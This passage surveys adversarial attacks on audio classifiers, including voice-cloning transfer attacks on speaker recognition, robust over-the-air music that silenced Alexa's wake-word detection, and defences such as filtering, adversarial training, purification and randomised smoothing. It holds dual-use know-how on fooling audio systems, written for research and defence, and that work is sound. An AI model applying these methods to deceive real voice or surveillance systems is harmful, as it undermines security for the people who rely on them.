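In the speech study, Duan and colleagues attacked speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking. The attacker has only a few seconds of the target person's voice and never queries the victim model. The attacker uses voice-cloning software to make many more recordings from that one, then trains a substitute model on them. Duan and colleagues also proposed a single number to address the two recurring questions in research on these attacks.

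They measured transfer by the match rate $m$, the share of adversarial examples that make the substitute and the victim give the same wrong name. For a given type of added sound, the transferability–perception ratio is

$$\mathrm{TPR}=\frac{m}{8-q},$$

where $q$ is the forest's predicted rating from 1 to 7. The denominator is 1 for perfect quality and 7 for the worst. An attack that transfers 20% of the time with a rating of 6 scores $0.2/2=0.10$.

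Everyday sounds such as running water transferred best, with average match rates of 23% to 27%, depending on the substitute, compared with 15% to 22% for changes of pitch or speed and 11% to 14% for noise. Listeners also rated them better overall than the other two types, whereas an attacker using noise usually has to choose between transferring well and sounding acceptable. This fits the music study, in which changing the sound's character achieved more than reducing its volume. But musical sounds did poorly when added to speech.

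The published ratios don't fit the formula well. For everyday sounds, with eight seconds of the target's voice, the paper gives a ratio of 0.25. The match rates for the same case also average 0.25, so the predicted quality would have to be a perfect 7. The finished attack, which mixes such sounds, had average predicted ratings of 4.1 when the original and target speakers had the same gender and 3.9 when they did not. Its higher limit on added energy may explain some of the difference, but the earlier examples still seem unlikely to have been flawless.

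The ratio is partly arbitrary. The 8 in the denominator was chosen to keep it from reaching zero, not for any reason related to hearing or transfer, and changing it to 9 can change which attack scores higher. With 8, an attack that transfers 50% of the time and has a rating of 2 scores 0.083, below the 0.10 of the quieter attack above. With 9, it scores 0.071 and the quieter attack scores 0.067. The two attacks also get similar scores even though they suit different uses: the quieter one would suit a listener who pays attention, and the louder one a system whose audio no one hears. Reporting both numbers separately avoids these problems. Liu and colleagues do this for their attack on music, though they measure success on the attacked model instead of transfer. Their white-box version reduced a genre classifier's accuracy to 47% and received an average rating of 3.8 out of 5 for how hard the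 change was to notice. The Carlini–Wagner attack reduced accuracy to 51% and was rated 3.3. The newer attack did better on both measures, so no combined score was necessary.

The finished speech attack succeeded 46% to 81% of the time against open-source systems and 48% to 58% of the time against smart speakers in a room. Duan's doctoral dissertation at the University of South Florida, *Advancing Adversarial Audio* (2024), combines the music and speech studies. It presents them as solutions to two practical problems, the damage noise does to music and the many queries that attacks on speech systems usually need.

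### Defences against added instruments

Duan and colleagues discuss several defences against their music attack but test none of them. They expect compression and similar processing to fail. These methods can remove faint noise, but the added notes are strong musical sounds, which compression is designed to keep. A video site also has reason to avoid processing that degrades its users' music.

They consider fingerprints that include pitch and rhythm more promising, because the attack leaves both largely unchanged. However, estimating the pitch of several instruments at once takes far more computation than finding peaks. These fingerprints might also produce false matches between two performances of the same piece, which share most of their notes and much of their timing. Wang's method can tell such recordings apart.

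Adversarial training usually prepares a model for perturbations below a certain Lp norm, and an added violin may far exceed that limit. Defenders could train on examples with a low qDev instead, but producing them in large numbers requires gradients, which qDev does not provide. The attackers had to search by trial and error for the same reason. Duan and colleagues suggest finding a smooth approximation to qDev. Certified defences, which prove that no perturbation within a given limit can change the model's answer, would need a similar approximation.

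The 2025 study with 200 volunteers applied the idea using a different measure. Its model of similarity is a neural network, so the researchers could use its gradients to generate training examples that the model rates as close to the original. Under several attacks designed around human hearing, an undefended genre classifier was 3.5% accurate. Ordinary adversarial training raised this to 33%, and training with the perceptual measure raised it to 46.5%. Accuracy on unaltered music fell from 82.8% to 81.8%. Judging by the study's description of its "perceptual" attacks, they did not include Duan and colleagues' added instruments. The test also used a genre classifier, which is a different kind of system from a copyright detector.

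## Which changes to the sound and which defences stop the attacks

In most of the experiments so far, the classifier received exactly the file the attack produced. In practice, a website may compress an upload, and a microphone picks up noise and echoes. Subramanian and colleagues tested whether their 2019 adversarial examples against five sound-event networks still worked after such changes. A defender could also make these changes on purpose to disrupt a perturbation before the recording reaches the classifier.

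### Noise, echo and compression

The table averages the results over all five networks and four attacks. Its last column shows the drawback of using each change as a defence, measured as the share of unattacked recordings whose label it changed.

| Change to the recording | Right label restored | Attack's label kept | Other wrong label | Unaltered recordings with a changed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
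| White noise, 20 dB | 73.7% | 3.4% | 22.9% | 13.3% |
| White noise, 40 dB | 63.7% | 31.7% | 4.6% | 2.1% |
| White noise, 60 dB | 17.6% | 81.0% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Reverberation of a large hall | 67.1% | 4.1% | 28.8% | 17.2% |
| MP3, 48 kbps | 50.2% | 45.0% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| MP3, 128 kbps | 15.7% | 83.7% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Everything above 10 kHz removed | 44.9% | 47.9% | 7.2% | 8.1% |
| Everything above 4 kHz removed | 41.7% | 27.9% | 30.3% | 44.6% |

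MP3 compression at 128 kbps, an ordinary quality for music, does little to stop attacks that use uploaded files. Playing the file in a hall would defeat nearly all of these attacks, although the classifier would still often give a wrong label.

Noise at 20 dB restores the most labels, but a defender who doesn't know which recordings are adversarial has to add it to all of them. If one recording in 1,000 is adversarial, the noise has about a 74% chance of correcting its label and changes the labels of about 133 others. Noise at 40 dB corrects almost as many attacks and changes only 21 other labels. It might work better for detecting attacks than for correcting them, since it changed the labels of 68% of the adversarial examples but only 2% of the unaltered recordings. Even so, with one adversarial recording in 1,000, there would be about 30 false alarms for each attack detected.

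Results varied widely between networks, which the averages don't show. Noise at 20 dB restored 98% of the labels on dense-mel but only 59% on VGG13. Removing everything above 10 kHz restored about 97% on dense-wav, the network that takes raw waveforms, and 72% on dense-mel. On VGG13, neither 20 dB noise nor reverberation restored any gunshot labels, which is a problem for the surveillance systems that motivate much of this research.

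### Why such small perturbations are fragile

One reason is that some attacks stop altering the sound as soon as the label changes. After noise at 40 dB, only 16% of DeepFool's examples kept the attack's label, compared with 44% of those from the untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack, which pushes further past the decision boundary. This can't be the whole explanation, because the targeted attacks produced their chosen labels with an average confidence of at least 0.97, yet only about 1% of their examples kept those labels after noise at 20 dB.

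Random noise restored the right label 74% of the time, which suggests that the boundaries between labels curve around the adversarial examples, leaving them in narrow regions that most random steps lead out of. Flat boundaries explain much about adversarial examples, but not this result. If an adversarial example lay just past a flat boundary between two labels, random noise would be as likely to push it further in as to push it back, so noise could restore the right label at most half the time.

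The logarithm in the log-mel input probably contributes too. Suppose a quiet frequency band has an energy of 1 and a perturbation raises it to about 100, a change of 20 dB. The perturbations in these experiments had an average signal-to-noise ratio of roughly 50 dB, so noise added at a ratio of 20 dB has about 1,000 times their energy. If the noise puts an energy of 100,000 into that band, adding the perturbation changes the level by at most about 0.3 dB, so the change that fooled the network almost disappears from its input. Subramanian and colleagues also suspect that the added sound masks the perturbation, and they point out that an attacker could make the perturbation louder.

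Later attacks use louder perturbations. Su and colleagues attacked sound-event detectors with perturbations at least about as strong as white noise at 20 dB. In speech, *IO-RAE* (2026) describes a method that uses strong perturbations to keep machines from transcribing private recordings, and lets the owner remove them later. Smoothing, filtering, and MP3 and Opus compression made the method less reliable at producing a chosen wrong transcript, but the recogniser still mistranscribed the original speech almost every time. The 2019 results are therefore good evidence only about very quiet perturbations.

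### Attackers who expect the distortion

An attacker who knows that a recording will pass through noise, echo or compression can include these changes in the search. The method, called expectation over transformation, comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), a paper on images. Let $t$ be a distortion drawn at random from a set $T$, such as echoes from rooms of different sizes. The attack solves

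$$\max_r\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(k\mid t(x+r))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d\big(t(x+r),t(x)\big)\big]\le\epsilon.$$

The first expression is the average log-probability of the chosen label $k$ after distortion. The second limits the distance $d$ between the altered and original inputs after both have gone through the same distortion. At each step, the software draws several distortions, backpropagates through them and averages the gradients. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), this produced 3D-printed objects that fooled an image classifier from different angles.

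An attack usually needs a larger perturbation to survive distortion. For example, a classifier might change its label when a score rises by 1. Each unit of high-frequency perturbation raises the score by 2, and each unit of low-frequency perturbation raises it by 1. The smallest successful perturbation has 0.4 units of high frequencies and 0.2 of low ones, with an L2 norm of 0.45. A filter that removes the high frequencies leaves a score increase of only 0.2, so the attack fails. A perturbation that works with and without the filter needs 1 unit of low frequencies, which makes it 7 dB louder. Qin and colleagues' speech attack also became much easier to hear when they optimised it for simulated rooms.

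An attack may survive distortions that the attacker did not plan for. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that adversarial images built to withstand random noise also survived other changes better than ordinary adversarial images did. Researchers have not shown that this holds for music or everyday sounds.

### Music that kept a voice assistant from responding

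The clearest demonstration of an attack played through the air is *Adversarial Music* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2019), which aimed to stop Amazon's Alexa from detecting its wake word, the name people say to activate it. The researchers had no access to the detector, so they built a substitute from Amazon's published descriptions. They synthesised a sequence of guitar-like notes instead of adding noise, and used gradients to adjust the notes' pitch and volume. The search averaged over simulated rooms and included a penalty for exceeding the masking threshold.

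The real device recognised 10% of spoken wake words, down from 92%. The team also reports that the F1 score, which combines missed words and false alarms, fell from 0.925 to 0.110. The 0.110 figure is doubtful because it depends on a precision of 0.11, or about eight false alarms for every correct detection, while the team describes false alarms as relatively uncommon.

This experiment had good controls, unlike most of the transfer experiments described earlier. Random notes from the same synthesiser, random melodies and real guitar music, all played at the same volume, almost never stopped the device from responding. The effect also disappeared when Li and colleagues left the simulated rooms out of the search. The optimised notes must therefore have caused the failure, not just the presence of music.

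Like a universal perturbation, the same piece of music worked for many utterances, and it could play in a loop. It didn't need to be inaudible, because background music doesn't seem suspicious. But suppressing one short word is much easier than producing a chosen label. Also, only two people spoke the wake word in the physical tests, and the substitute model closely followed the published design. The result applies to the device as it was in 2019.

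### A support vector machine instead of a network

Some researchers have tried to build classifiers that are harder to fool. *A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2019) used a support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

The system turns a recording into wavelet spectrograms, compresses them to half their size and smooths them with a small neural network trained to remove noise. It then describes small patches of each spectrogram by their local gradients and compares these descriptions with typical patterns found in training. The SVM classifies the recording from these comparisons instead of from the spectrogram itself. The smoothing network and the compression contributed most to robustness, which fits the idea that adversarial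 perturbations rely on fine detail.

The team tested the system on three collections of everyday sounds. The table compares it with two neural networks and a plain linear SVM, averaged over the collections and two kinds of spectrogram. The last row is calculated from the published results for one attack designed for SVMs. The table omits a second SVM attack because it corrupts the training labels instead of altering a recording.

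| | GoogLeNet | AlexNet | Linear SVM | New system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered recordings | 81% | 79% | 65% | 75% |
| Fooled by attacks built on neural networks | 95% | 94% | 67% | 51% |
| Fooled by an attack built for SVMs | 49% | 47% | 93% | 60% |

The new system was six points less accurate than GoogLeNet, but attacks fooled it much less often. However, the second row compares direct attacks on the two networks with transferred attacks on the two SVMs, which makes the SVMs look more robust than they are. Attacks designed for SVMs fooled the new system 60% of the time and the networks only about half the time.

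Many attacks transferred between the two kinds of classifier in both directions, though the success rates probably include ordinary mistakes. On ESC-50, the dataset with the most classes, attacks built on networks fooled the new system about 50% of the time, but it already mislabelled about 40% of unaltered recordings. Transfer may therefore account for only about ten percentage points of the success rate.

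The 60% may also underestimate what a determined attacker could do. The steps that describe and group the patches are hard to differentiate, so a gradient attack cannot easily work back from the SVM's score to the recording. Two of the same researchers later warned that many defences only hide the gradient and fail against stronger attacks. Hoedt and colleagues did test their recommender defence with an attack that approximates its non-differentiable distance.

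### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training leaves the network's gradients intact. Kereliuk and colleagues trained genre networks on single-step adversarial examples in 2015, with little success. In *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal (2020) trained six image-style networks on examples made with the fast gradient sign method. They tested the networks on two collections of everyday sounds, using four kinds of input picture and six attacks.

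Before training, the attacks fooled every network over 90% of the time, by the team's measure. After training, the rate fell to between 49% and 59% when the team set a fixed limit on the perturbation's L2 norm. Without the limit, the rate rose above 90% again, but the perturbations had to be 1.4 to 2.9 times as large as before training, with an average of 2.0 over all the networks and inputs.

A factor of 2 is only 6 dB. If the same held for audio samples, an attacker who had needed a perturbation at 50 dB would now need one at 44 dB, which might still be hard to hear. However, Sallo and colleagues altered spectrograms and report no listening test. The defence also lowered accuracy on unaltered recordings by between 7 and 29 percentage points, or 18 on average, which outweighs its benefit for a system that rarely faces an attack.

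More recent work on birdsong suggests that the loss of accuracy is avoidable. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) added a penalty to the usual training loss when the network produced different outputs for a recording and its altered version. They also perturbed the network's weights during training so that it wouldn't depend on their exact values.

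Performance on unaltered test recordings rose by up to a relative 10.5%. One network's score for how well performance holds up under attack rose from 0.74 to 0.89. The training recordings focused on individual birds, while the test recordings were made with different equipment left outdoors and contained overlapping calls. Learning to ignore small adversarial changes may also have taught the networks to ignore some of these differences. In the 2020 experiments, the training and test recordings came from the same collections, so there was less room for this kind of improvement. Heinrich and colleagues also attacked spectrograms, so their robustness figures don't show how loud a perturbation in the recording would have to be.

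### Cleaning the recording first

Another defence, purification, is meant to remove the perturbation before classification. *De-AntiFake* (2025) describes filtering, compression and smoothing as easy to use but ineffective. Newer systems use a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noisy recordings into clean ones, in the hope that it will remove the perturbation along with the noise.

Most of this research concerns speech. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) proposes adjusting the strength of the cleaning for each recording. This could reduce the damage to recordings that nobody has attacked, which is the main drawback of adding noise to everything.

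A purifier needs to be tested against attackers who know about it. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) tests an attacker who computes gradients through the purifier and the voice-checking system together. Adversarial examples built this way failed when the researchers removed the purifier, so an attacker would need to know whether a service uses the purifier.

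### A guarantee from many noisy copies

All these defences might fail against a better attack. Randomised smoothing instead gives a mathematical guarantee, though only for small perturbations. It makes many copies of a recording, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_k\;\Pr_{\varepsilon}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)=k\big],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

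Here $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. If the winning label has a probability of at least $p>1/2$, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.977 about 2.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the recording, and a perturbation moves the whole cloud. In the worst case, a flat boundary lies directly across its path, with a share $p$ of the copies on the near side. The centre of the cloud is then $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations from the boundary, and the majority changes only when the centre crosses it. With $\sigma=0.02$ and $p=0.977$, the cloud can move by 0.04 before the majority changes. Any other arrangement of the labels with the same $p$ is at least as safe, so the guarantee holds for any attack.

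*Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) applied this to one-second spoken words and five-second everyday sounds. It used 10,000 noisy copies of each recording to estimate a lower bound on $p$. "Certified" in the table means the label was correct and the radius was above zero.

| Recordings | Noise $\sigma$ | Certified | Median radius | SNR of a perturbation at that radius |
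|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken words | 0.0025 | 92.3% | 0.0080 | 84.0 dB |
| Spoken words | 0.02 | 92.1% | 0.0640 | 65.9 dB |
| Everyday sounds | 0.0025 | 68.7% | 0.0080 | 91.0 dB |
| Everyday sounds | 0.02 | 65.5% | 0.0640 | 72.9 dB |

A classifier can therefore have a high certified percentage even if the radius is tiny. Even the largest radius for everyday sounds covers only perturbations up to about a fourteenth of the amplitude of a 50 dB attack, the typical level in 2019. The smoothed classifier might still label sounds correctly beyond the radius, but this isn't guaranteed.

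The median radii also depend more on the procedure than on the network. If all 10,000 copies agree, the statistical lower bound on $p$ is 0.9993, which gives a radius of 3.2 times $\sigma$. Every median in the table equals this maximum. Doubling the radius with more copies alone would take nearly 100 billion of them per recording, so stronger noise is the practical way to enlarge it. Accuracy had barely fallen at the highest noise setting, so Park and colleagues could probably have used stronger noise.

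The length of the recordings limits how much further this can go. The published SNRs imply that the software scaled every recording to a root-mean-square amplitude of 1, so noise with $\sigma=0.02$ has an SNR of 34 dB. For a five-second clip of 80,000 samples, the perturbation at the maximum radius is about 39 dB quieter than the noise. Covering attacks at an SNR of 50 dB would therefore take noise at an SNR of about 11 dB, which is louder than the 20 dB noise that changed 13% of labels in 2019. Training on noisy recordings could reduce the number of changed labels, but longer clips would need even louder noise.

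### Where the noise is added

Park and colleagues mainly argue that a radius means little unless researchers state where they added the noise. The guarantee covers changes to whichever representation received the noise, the waveform or the log-mel spectrogram. The two radii are in different units, and there is no fixed conversion between them.

With $\sigma=0.02$, smoothing the log-mel table certified 68.4% of the everyday sounds, compared with 65.5% for the waveform. This comparison is misleading because a minute change to a quiet passage can greatly change the log-mel table. If a perturbation raises the energy in one nearly silent band from a hundred-millionth to a millionth, the natural logarithm rises by 4.6, which is 72 times the maximum radius of 0.064, although the sound itself may barely change. A guarantee for the table could therefore exclude a perturbation that a guarantee for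 the waveform would cover. An attacker who edits recordings can exploit this difference, so certifying the waveform is safer.

Any processing between the added noise and the network also affects the guarantee. When the software clipped the noisy samples to between −1 and 1, the certified share fell from 92.3% to 80.1% for words and from 68.7% to 53.7% for everyday sounds. The guarantee then covers the clipping and the network as one system, not the network without clipping. This is what a developer needs if the finished product also clips its input.

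The team reports that clipping changed the waveform over 200 times as much as the noise did, probably because of the scaling. With a root-mean-square amplitude of 1, many samples in the original recordings already lie outside the permitted range, so clipping cuts off the recordings' peaks. On the published figures, clipping changed the spoken words by about 68% of their L2 norm, while the noise amounted to 0.25%. The drop in accuracy is therefore mostly due to the effect of clipping on the recordings, though the point about what the guarantee covers still stands.

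### What the radius means to a listener

An L2 radius limits a perturbation's total energy but not how that energy is spread over time, so the guarantee applies equally to a long, quiet perturbation and a short, louder one. The largest median radius is 0.064. In a five-second clip with a root-mean-square amplitude of 1, a perturbation of that size spread evenly is a hiss 73 dB below the recording, which nobody would hear. Concentrated in a hundredth of a second, it is only 46 dB below the recording's average level. In a single sample, it is a click 24 dB below that level, which a listener might notice in a pause.

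The guarantee also doesn't cover some changes that no one would notice. Turning the volume up by 1%, or less than 0.1 dB, changes the same clip by 2.8 in L2 norm, about 44 times the radius. Rescaling every recording to the same loudness would undo that change, but noise hidden under a loud chord or a delay of a fraction of a millisecond can also be inaudible and fall outside the radius. A guarantee that no inaudible change can alter the label would have to be based on the masking threshold instead of the total energy.
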